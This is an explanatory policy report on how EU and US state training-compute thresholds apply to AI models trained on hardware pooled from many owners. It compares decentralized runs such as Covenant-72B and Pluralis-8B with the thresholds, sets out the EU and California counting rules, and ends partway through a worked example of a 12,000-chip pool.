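# How training-compute thresholds count AI training runs pooled from many owners

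## What do training-compute thresholds measure, and what is a pooled training run?

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set by law. A developer that uses more than that number to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes on duties such as publishing safety documents, reporting dangerous incidents or notifying a regulator. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations for its most closely supervised class of general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets it at 10^26.

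Both figures are easiest to apply to a company that trains a model in its own data centers, because the company owns the chips, keeps the records and can count the operations. According to Kryś, Sharma and Egan's *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), startups have also been training models over ordinary internet connections since around the beginning of 2024, using hardware on different continents. A training run is pooled when several independent owners supply the hardware for one model. The run still has a total number of operations, but nobody owns all the machines, and it is much less clear who should calculate that total.

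### Operations, speed and the stages of training

These laws set their thresholds in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. A FLOP figure is a total, which people often confuse with FLOP per second, a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance a car has traveled. In this analogy, a chip's FLOP per second is the car's speed and a threshold is a set distance.

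Four quantities determine the total for a run:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. Ten thousand chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and a utilization of 40 percent, together perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and pass 10^25 operations after about 29 days. One thousand such chips need about 290 days. Both runs are the same size for legal purposes, so using slow or scattered hardware does not by itself exempt a run.

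Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, they run a very large and varied dataset through the model. The model predicts the next fragment of text, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual next fragment. The software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the correct fragment more likely. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular task. In reinforcement learning, the model generates whole answers, a scoring rule grades them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

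No agreed standard exists for measuring training compute, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, and most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The EU and state laws also count later stages of training, so a published estimate can be lower than the legal total. The thresholds do not count the compute used to run the finished model for users, called inference, which can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude over the life of a popular model.

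### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators want to regulate the models most likely to be dangerous, but nobody can list a model's abilities before it exists, so they use compute as a proxy. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute, data and parameters that go into a model and the error in its predictions. As the inputs grow together, the error falls smoothly. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps are an artifact of scoring each answer as simply right or wrong. Jumps measured this way still matter to a regulator, because users also care whether an answer is right or wrong.

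Compute is also a practical measure. A developer must budget for chips and time in advance, so it can estimate the total before training begins, and an outsider with access to the records can verify it afterward. Large totals cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold excludes most universities and small firms. Because the total can be estimated in advance, the EU Act can require a provider to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will meet the threshold, and SB 53 can cover a person who has begun training and intends to use enough compute, as well as one who has finished.

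But compute is a crude measure of danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, after three years, 10^25 operations would train a model as capable as one that previously took 1.6 × 10^26. Techniques applied after pre-training can add as much capability as a fivefold increase in training compute, and some add more than a twentyfold increase would. Very small specialized models can also be dangerous. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to find toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

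For these reasons the article recommends treating a threshold as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny. EU law comes close to this approach, because a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 operations may argue that it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold. The definitions in the state laws leave no room for such an argument. Under them, a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) is a frontier model if and only if it took more than 10^26 operations.

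### The thresholds and the duties attached to them

The EU uses two compute figures with different legal weight. The AI Act itself sets the 10^25 figure, while the 10^23 figure comes from non-binding European Commission guidelines. The Commission's FAQ presents 10^23 as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided the model can also generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. A model may still be general-purpose below this figure, or too narrow to qualify above it.

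In the United States, the 10^26 threshold first appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but state laws have since used the same number. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois figure to the order. California was the first state to act. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*), with an effective date of 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. The revision brought it into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier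 AI Developers*, 2026).

Illinois followed with SB 315. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), or on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model in almost the same words, based on three texts: the copy of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws; the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

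As of October 2026 the thresholds stand as follows.

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Status | Main duties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, indicative | Duties apply from 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026; models already on the market by the first date have until 2 August 2027 | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, copyright policy, public summary of training content; partial exemption for open-source models | European Commission |
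| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25, presumption | Same dates | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity; open-source models included | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Transparency report at deployment, incident reports within 15 days; for large developers also a published safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | AGORA |
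| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; some duties start 1 January 2028 | Much as in New York; large developers also pay for a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |
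| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Revoked | Reports on training activity, safety-test results and protective measures | *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* |

In all three states, a large developer is one whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A pooled community project with little income could therefore pass 10^26 and have to provide a transparency report and incident reports, but no safety framework and, in Illinois, no audit. New York's civil-penalty clause names only large developers. The EU's presumption starts at 10^25, ten times lower, and has no revenue test, so a growing pooled project would probably face serious obligations in Europe first.

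### How a pooled run works

Large-scale training splits the work among many chips even inside a single data center. Usually this is done through data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. After every batch, the groups exchange and average their changes so that the copies stay identical. Fast cables keep these exchanges short within a data center, but over the internet they can leave the chips idle most of the time. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, a batch takes 4 seconds to process and an exchange takes 60, so the chips compute for only 4 of every 64 seconds, a utilization of 6.25 percent.

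Low-communication training gets around this by cutting the number of exchanges or the amount of data in each. DiLoCo (Distributed Low Communication) is a leading method of this type. In outline, a pooled run that uses it begins when a coordinator, the person or body that starts or steers the run, fixes the model's design and initial parameters. Each contributor downloads a full copy of the model and takes a separate portion of the data. The contributor's machines then train that copy independently for as many as 500 batches, and the copies gradually diverge.

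At the end of the round, each contributor calculates how far its parameters have moved and sends only that change, often compressed. A central server, or a protocol running among the machines, averages the changes. During the round, each contributor's copy is updated by a local optimizer, the rule that turns measured errors into new parameter values. A second optimizer now applies the average to the shared model, and everyone downloads the merged model and begins another round. DeMo (Decoupled Momentum), a related method, keeps the frequent exchanges but sends less data in each one.

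With *k* batches between exchanges, utilization in the example above becomes 4*k* / (4*k* + 60). For *k* = 1, utilization is 6.25 percent. For *k* = 500, the machines work for 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes) before a 60-second exchange, and utilization rises to 97 percent, so the same hardware performs more than fifteen times as many operations in a day. Low-communication methods make large operation totals feasible on scattered hardware, but they don't reduce the number of operations a given training plan needs.

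Contributors can also come and go. If one machine fails, the others continue training, and a replacement can download the current model from them. In the most open designs, a newcomer can join without approval, and other participants, called validators, check cryptographic proofs that it did the work it claims. Splitting the model so that each contributor holds only part of it would let smaller machines take part, but Kryś and colleagues consider it an open question whether communication can be reduced by a comparable amount in that case.

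It is also unclear how much capability a given amount of pooled compute produces. Early experiments with low-communication methods matched or beat conventional training, and one follow-up study found that the methods become more effective as models grow. But the models that startups had pre-trained across continents by mid-2025 did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size. The startups mostly wanted to show that such training was possible, so the gap may close. If it persists, a threshold calibrated on data-center models will somewhat overstate what a pooled model can do.

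Reinforcement learning suits pools even better than pre-training does. In pre-training, each prediction the model makes (a forward pass) comes with a correction to its parameters (a backward pass). When developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to reason, it may make a thousand forward passes for every correction, because it has to write out many trial answers first. A contributor who only generates those answers needs less memory and sends back just text and scores. Kryś and colleagues note that one Apple M3 Ultra machine with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Consumer hardware could therefore do a large part of a run's arithmetic without updating the model, so it matters whether a counting rule includes the arithmetic used to generate answers.

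### Distributed and decentralized training

Both big companies and volunteers can use all these techniques, and writers on AI policy often treat "distributed" and "decentralized" as synonyms. Kryś and colleagues propose using "distributed" for training that a central entity coordinates across physically distant sites, and "decentralized" for training on hardware that a community provides, without a central coordinating entity.

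Companies distribute training across sites mainly to get enough electricity. The largest runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 80,000 households, and that much power is hard to find in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. A compute threshold is still fairly easy to apply to such runs, because one company directs each run and can add up the operations from all its sites.

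The paper's example of decentralized training is INTELLECT-1, a model that the startup Prime Intellect trained with many contributors in many locations. It fits the definition imperfectly because a company organized it. The paper acknowledges that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralized, and it distinguishes two ways a run can be centralized. A single server may merge the updates, or an organization may assign the tasks and monitor the machines. A run can have one without the other, so decentralization is a matter of degree, but it is usually clear who owns the hardware. "Pooled run" refers only to ownership, so it covers projects coordinated by a company or by a protocol.

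A pooled run raises three questions for a regulator applying a threshold such as 10^25 operations. The first is whether to count only the work that ended up in the final model or also the discarded updates, repeated computations and trial answers. The second is whose total it is, since the coordinator may own no chips and each contributor may have performed a tiny fraction of the operations. The third is who can check the total. SB 53 touches on this third question for all developers. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise each year on updating the law's definitions, and it must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who falls under them. In a pooled run, the records needed to verify this may be spread across machines belonging to hundreds of unrelated owners.

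## How close have pooled runs come to the thresholds?

Pooled runs are still well short of 10^25 operations. Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations to train. In March 2026, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues described it in *Covenant-72B* as the largest run of its kind to date. It would have to be about 21 times as large to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 210 times as large to reach the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. But it already used nearly five times the 10^23 operations that the European Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model.

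### The main runs

A standard formula estimates a run's total from two numbers that most projects publish:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a fragment of text, such as a short word. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass takes about four. The formula leaves out repeated and discarded work. It gives 2.6 × 10^22 operations for Pluralis-8B, a model that the startup Pluralis Research trained in May and June 2026. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, measured 3.1 × 10^22, about a fifth more.

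Lidin and colleagues compare Covenant-72B with two earlier pooled models: INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained in 2024, and Consilience 40B, which the startup Nous Research trained on its Psyche network in 2025. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists two of the company's smaller runs, Node0-7.5B and Pluralis-13B. Pluralis reports that Node0 used more than 1,700 consumer graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. The newest of these projects is CrowdGPT, a community effort. Its model card, *Crowd-v1*, describes a model with random initial parameters that is ready for training.

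| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Contributors | Compute by formula | Multiple missing to 10^25 | Multiple missing to 10^26 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 machines at once, approved participants only | 6.0 × 10^22 | 167 | 1,670 | Lidin and colleagues |
| Consilience 40B (Psyche) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants only | 2.9 × 10^23 | 35 | 350 | Lidin and colleagues |
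| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | Over 1,700 GPUs | 1.6 × 10^21 | 6,100 | 61,000 | Pluralis |
| Covenant-72B | Report of March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70 in all, about 17 at a time | 4.8 × 10^23 | 21 | 210 | Lidin and colleagues |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines in all, about 60 at a time | 2.6 × 10^22 | 390 | 3,900 | Avraham and colleagues |
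| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | – | 4.9 × 10^21 | 2,100 | 21,000 | Pluralis |
| Crowd-v1 (CrowdGPT) | 2026, before training | 0.66 billion | None yet | – | – | – | – | CrowdGPT |

Only Consilience 40B and Covenant-72B exceed 10^23. Crowd-v1 is so small that it would need about 25 trillion tokens to get there.

The contributor counts are of registered identities and machines, not owners. The company Covenant AI coordinated its Covenant-72B run through a blockchain called Bittensor, and the figure of 70 refers to identities registered there. An identity can change hands, so 70 is a minimum. Pluralis-8B's 330 outside machines came from 208 internet addresses, and one owner may have used several addresses. Pluralis also supplied much of the hardware itself. It divided the model into seven consecutive stages, ran the first and last entirely on its own machines, and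 kept four of its machines in each of the others. During a stable stretch of the run, the first and last stages alone accounted for 30 percent of the pool's peak speed.

0G Labs, a blockchain company, claims a model with 107 billion parameters, larger than any in the table. It is unclear whether independent owners supplied the hardware, so the model may not be a pooled one. Total training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. A model of that size would pass 10^25 operations only after about 16 trillion tokens, thirteen times as many as Consilience 40B used.

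### Covenant-72B and its centrally trained rivals

For Covenant-72B the formula works out as follows:

6 × (72 × 10^9 parameters) × (1.1 × 10^12 tokens) ≈ 4.75 × 10^23 operations

With the same number of parameters, the run would have needed 23 trillion tokens to reach 10^25. Developers usually increase parameters and data together. Training a model with about 330 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens would also reach 10^25.

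Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are expensive data-center processors, could join. Each participant trained for 20 minutes between exchanges of updates. Covenant AI merged updates from at most 20 participants per round, and the average was 16.9.

Lidin and colleagues compared the resulting model with two centrally trained models of similar size, LLM360's K2 (65 billion parameters) and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. The scores below are percentages of correct answers. MMLU tests academic and professional knowledge, ARC-Challenge tests school science, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage.

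| Model | Training | Compute by formula | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Pooled | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | Central | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Central | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Central | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 |
| Consilience 40B | Pooled | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
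| INTELLECT-1 | Pooled | 6.0 × 10^22 | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |

Covenant-72B beat LLaMA-2-70B on two of the report's seven tests, with 57 percent of its compute, and beat K2 on three. Most of the margins were small. These results are still a large improvement on those of the earlier pooled models. Consilience 40B, for example, did no better than guessing on MMLU, a test with four options per question, although its training took more than three times the compute of LLaMA-2-7B.

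The comparison is weaker evidence about pooled training than it looks. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to choose better training data. Covenant AI ended the run with a short phase on selected text, including instructions, code and mathematics, which may have helped on exam-style questions. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not control for differences in data and training recipes. The comparison shows that a pool can produce a competent model at this scale, but not how much better the same recipe would have done in one data center.

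After the pooled run, Covenant AI fine-tuned the model offline for use as a chatbot. The chat version scored higher than K2's chat version on a test of following instructions, 64.7 percent to 45.5, but lower on school mathematics problems, 63.9 percent to 79.0.

Pluralis-8B had a better-controlled comparison. Avraham and colleagues trained a reference model on one uniform cluster with the same data and compression methods. The pooled model's prediction error stayed slightly above the reference model's, but they stopped the reference run after 27,000 training steps, while the pooled run continued to 60,000. Because both runs used compression, the comparison measures the damage from unreliable and uneven machines but leaves out any damage from compression.

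### The hardware needed to cross the thresholds

Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second at the precision typically used for training. At 40 percent utilization, over 180 days, one chip performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 180 × 86,400 ≈ 6.2 × 10^21 operations.

A run of that length therefore needs about 1,600 H100s to reach 10^25 and about 16,000 to reach 10^26. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so even 16,000 would be about 0.1% of it.

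Covenant-72B's published settings can also be used to estimate how many peers a run would need to reach the thresholds. In each round, a peer trained on 30 batches of 192 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long. By the formula, that is about 5.1 × 10^18 operations in 21 minutes, including the time for exchanging updates. At that rate, a peer would perform 6.2 × 10^22 operations in 180 days. Reaching 10^25 in that time would take about 160 such peers, eight times as many as Covenant AI admitted to a round, and reaching 10^26 would take about 1,600.

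Runs on consumer hardware are much further from the thresholds. The whole Pluralis-8B pool, including the company's own machines, had the peak speed of about 40 H100s and used 24 percent of it. At the pace of its 40-day run, the pool would need about 36 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

Pluralis admitted about 60 outside machines at a time and received applications from 612 internet addresses over the run. If each address had supplied one machine of the average speed in the middle stages for 180 days, at the same utilization, the total would have been about 8 × 10^23 operations, a twelfth of the EU threshold of 10^25. A pool that crosses that threshold in the next few years will probably consist mostly of data-center servers with many different owners, with home computers playing a small part.

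### Epoch AI's forecast and the runs of 2026

In the December 2025 Epoch AI review, for which he and his colleagues examined more than 100 papers, Jaime Sevilla found that the compute of decentralized projects had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year. Frontier training compute was growing only 5-fold a year but was about 1,000 times larger. If both rates held, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. Sevilla thinks this is unlikely before 2030. He thinks the engineering problems can be solved, and expects projects to be limited first by how much hardware owners are willing to contribute.

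Sevilla looked at two earlier networks to estimate how much hardware training pools could attract. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. A training run at that speed would reach about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, which Sevilla equates with a one-gigawatt AI site able to train a model with 3 × 10^27 operations. From these he infers that today's pools could grow 30 to 3,000 times and, with longer runs, train models on 50 to 5,000 times more compute.

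Some of the figures are inconsistent. Sevilla says the fast growth could last three to six years, but at 20-fold growth a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. He also puts Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, while the settings in the company's report imply about 8 × 10^16 with 20 peers. His lower bound of 30-fold growth fits the lower figure better, because Folding@home's peak is 30 times that figure and less than 3 times the higher one.

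The 2026 runs suggest that the compute used in pooled training is growing more slowly than 20 times a year. Covenant-72B used about eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, whose report appeared 15 months earlier. That is growth of roughly 5 times a year, the same as Sevilla's rate for frontier training, so the gap between pooled and frontier runs did not close. Growth at 20 times a year would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Covenant-72B is an imperfect test of the forecast, because it was already in progress when Sevilla wrote.

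The two later Pluralis runs were much smaller. Pluralis's compute grew faster at first, rising sixteenfold in nine months from Node0 to Pluralis-8B, but Pluralis-13B, which the company describes as a systems test, used less than a fifth of Pluralis-8B's total. Nous Research has also moved to smaller models since Consilience 40B, which it called the largest distributed pre-training run up to then in *The Next Phase of Psyche*. The models at the top of the Psyche Foundation's list, updated more recently, have 4 billion parameters. None of these runs comes close to the "frontier-scale models" that Fair Observer's opinion piece *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) claims independent contributors are training outside corporate data centers.

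Sevilla's conclusion is about the frontier, which keeps moving. The legal thresholds are fixed unless amended, so pooled runs could cross them while remaining far behind the leading companies. A network the size of Folding@home at its peak would be enough to reach the EU threshold. If the compute used in pooled runs grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B in March 2026, a run would reach 10^25 around March 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year. With 5-fold growth, the dates would be early 2028 and mid-2029. These dates are extrapolated from very few runs and could be badly wrong if a single well-funded project appears, or if none does.

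### Why growth could continue

Developers have not yet used all the known ways to save bandwidth. INTELLECT-1 used only two basic ones, exchanging updates every 100 batches and rounding the numbers in each update to 8 bits. Sevilla calculates that rounding to 4 bits and sending only a quarter of the values would allow a model 8 times larger. Training data normally grows in proportion to model size, so the compute would rise 64-fold. Overlapping the exchanges with training could allow a further fourfold increase. He cautions that nobody has tested all these techniques together at scale.

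Covenant-72B supports part of this argument. Its updates were more than 146 times smaller than uncompressed ones, and each exchange took 70 seconds. INTELLECT-1's took 8.3 minutes, although the model was about a seventh of the size and synchronized less often. Covenant AI's machines spent 94.5 percent of their time computing, compared with 82.1 percent for INTELLECT-1. (This share counts time spent working, so it is higher than utilization measured against peak speed.)

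Pooled runs can also reach large compute totals through reinforcement learning. In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used it on more than 800 machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines generating trial answers used four times as much compute as those updating the model. Nous Research has also tried pooled hardware on a product. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the company trained the same model twice, once centrally and once on 24 Psyche nodes, and that the Psyche run was stable throughout.

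The companies building these networks are optimistic. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Pluralis sees no core technical obstacle to training with volunteers, and in *Democratizing AI*, Nous Research points to the large amount of computing power that sits idle around the world. Both companies have an interest in attracting contributors, but Pluralis did have more volunteers than places, and admitted only about a third of the 612 addresses that applied.

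### What could limit it

Bandwidth still excludes many people. Sevilla puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second. Without compression, synchronizing a 671-billion-parameter model over such connections would make its training take 5,000 years. Compression removes most of that delay, but the 2026 projects still needed fast connections. Covenant AI's 70-second exchanges assumed upload speeds of up to 110 megabits per second, and Pluralis required download speeds of at least 200.

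Memory may be a harder limit. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* that recent decentralized methods still train the entire model on each node. This is why each of Covenant AI's peers needed eight B200s, and every participant would need far more memory to train a model with 330 billion parameters.

Splitting the model avoids the problem if communication can be cut enough. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues left open whether it can be. Pluralis-8B provides some evidence that it can. Pluralis compressed the data passing between stages about 100-fold, and cards with 24 gigabytes of memory could take part. But the model was only about an eighth of Covenant-72B's size, and the company kept the most demanding jobs for its own machines. Those machines ran the first and last stages. They also did all the parameter averaging, because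 a volunteer leaving partway through could have spoiled a round.

Contributors also need a reason to stay. Covenant AI rewarded peers for useful updates, but participation fell below what it had planned for, so it had to extend the training schedule to reach its token target. Pluralis recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days. When many machines left at once, around step 40,000, the model's error rose and took a few thousand steps to recover. Reaching 10^25 would require keeping a much larger group together for months and finding the money to reward it.

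Adding machines brings diminishing returns too. Pluralis-8B processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of available computing power as a comparable model on H100s. Its last stage slowed the rest, but Pluralis chose not to add machines there because more copies of that stage might have diverged and slowed learning. In experiments with DiLoCo, the low-communication method behind INTELLECT-1, going from one node to eight reduced quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Sevilla extends this pattern to 10,000 nodes and estimates that they would need six times the compute of a central run to match its performance. By the same pattern, 160 peers would need about 2.7 times the compute, so a pooled run of 10^25 operations would produce a model about as good as a central run of 3.7 × 10^24.

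## Which operations count toward the total of a pooled run?

The EU threshold applies to a model, so operations on every contributor's machines count toward one total. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. "Its" refers to the model, and the sentence includes no condition about who owns the chips.

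In the simplest case, a coordinator and its contributors train a single model in one continuous run, from random initial parameters until release. Even then, the total is open to argument, because contributors compute some updates that nobody uses and validators may repeat calculations to catch cheating.

The threshold may also change, since the Commission can revise it through secondary legislation. The Commission's copy of the Act, current to 27 July 2026, marks no amendment to Article 51. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

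### The counting rules in the EU and California

Under *Recital 111* in the Act's preamble, cumulative computation includes compute used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training examples written by a model). Under the more general rule in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

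Discarded work can count under this rule. If a model writes 100 training examples and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts toward the total, because the developer needed the full set to choose from. The Commission makes an exception for synthetic data that anyone can access, because they may be indistinguishable from other public data.

The annex also excludes evaluations, experiments whose only benefit is what the researchers learn, and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade answers in reinforcement learning. It also excludes recomputation to save memory, which is useful on the small cards that volunteers own. During the forward pass, a machine normally stores intermediate results, called activations, for the backward pass. A card without enough memory can delete them and recalculate them later. Recalculating all of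 them amounts to a second forward pass, so the card performs about eight operations per parameter and token, of which only six count.

For models outside the systemic-risk class, the annex uses a narrower measure, counting only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". In pooled reinforcement learning, trial answers are much like synthetic data, so a project like INTELLECT-2 should probably count both generating them and updating the model toward the 10^25 threshold. In INTELLECT-2, the two together took five times as much compute as updating alone. For the 10^23 test, such a project could argue that only the updating counts.

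An open project might publish its trial answers and then claim the exception for public data. The annex's wording partly supports this, since it sets no date by which the data must be public and does not exclude a developer's own data. But the Commission's reason for the exception hardly applies, because a project can easily distinguish its own answers from other public text. The project also generated the answers to improve this particular model, and the recital covers generating data for that purpose.

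Releasing an early version doesn't restart the count. Under the guidelines, everything the provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run is development of the same model, even after release. All the earlier training also came before the later version was deployed, which weakens any argument for a restart based on the recital's phrase "prior to deployment".

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has a much shorter rule. It sets its threshold in "integer or floating-point operations" and counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. It contains no exclusions, estimation method or error margin. The near-identical definitions in New York and Illinois probably have the same gaps for pooled runs.

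California's reference to integer operations could matter for pools with unusual hardware. If some contributors trained with integer arithmetic, their work would clearly count in California. In the EU, both the Act and the guidelines refer to floating-point operations, so a provider could argue that integer operations fall outside the total.

| Operations | EU total for the 10^25 threshold | SB 53 total |
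|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded examples | Included | Not mentioned |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations and other purely diagnostic work | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Experiments that only inform the researchers | Excluded | Not mentioned |
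| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | Excluded | Not mentioned, but part of the run's computing |
| Integer operations | Not mentioned | Included |
| Rejected or lost updates | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Work repeated for checking | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Because of these differences, one run can have two legal totals. If every machine recomputed all its activations, a run with an EU total of 7.5 × 10^25 operations would have a California total of 10^26. The annex also has rules for merged weights and for distillation (training one model on another's outputs), which apply only when a run draws on more than one model.

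### Two ways to estimate the total

Providers may use any estimation method. The European Commission describes two. The one it calls hardware-based is the basic formula for training compute, which multiplies chips (*N*), seconds (*L*), peak speed (*H*) and utilization (*U*):

C = N · L · H · U

The architecture-based approach multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. For many language models this comes to the standard estimate from parameters (*P*) and training tokens (*D*):

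C ≈ 6 · P · D

The Commission recommends this shortcut only for some large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token needs a different calculation.

*D* counts a token each time the model trains on it. In one of the annex's examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters by making 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, and the Commission enters about 10 trillion tokens. Text therefore counts twice if a coordinator gives it to two contributors and merges both updates.

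Each operation adds one to the total, whatever its numerical precision. Many chips can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a coordinator using the hardware-based approach has to know which precision each group of machines used and enter the matching peak speed. The 6PD estimate does not depend on precision.

The two approaches suit different records. A coordinator always knows *P* and usually knows how many tokens went into the merged updates, so 6PD is easy to calculate, but it can miss contributors' work that didn't end up in those updates. The hardware-based approach can capture that work if someone measured utilization on machines the coordinator doesn't own. In its own examples, the Commission assumed 50 percent utilization where developers had not published a figure. That would be far too high for many pools, such as Pluralis-8B, whose machines averaged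 24 percent.

### A pool of 12,000 chips

Suppose a pool trains for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, on 2,000 H100s and 10,000 consumer cards. The H100s have better connections and reach 30 percent utilization, compared with 20 percent for the consumer cards. Speeds are in operations per second.

| Group | Chips | Peak speed per chip | Utilization | Speed achieved by the group | Total in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
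| H100s | 2,000 | 9.89 × 10^14 | 30% | 5.93 × 10^17 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Consumer cards | 10,000 | 1.65 × 10^14 | 20% | 3.30 × 10^17 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Whole pool | 12,000 | – | – | 9.23 × 10^17 | 7.2 × 10^24 |

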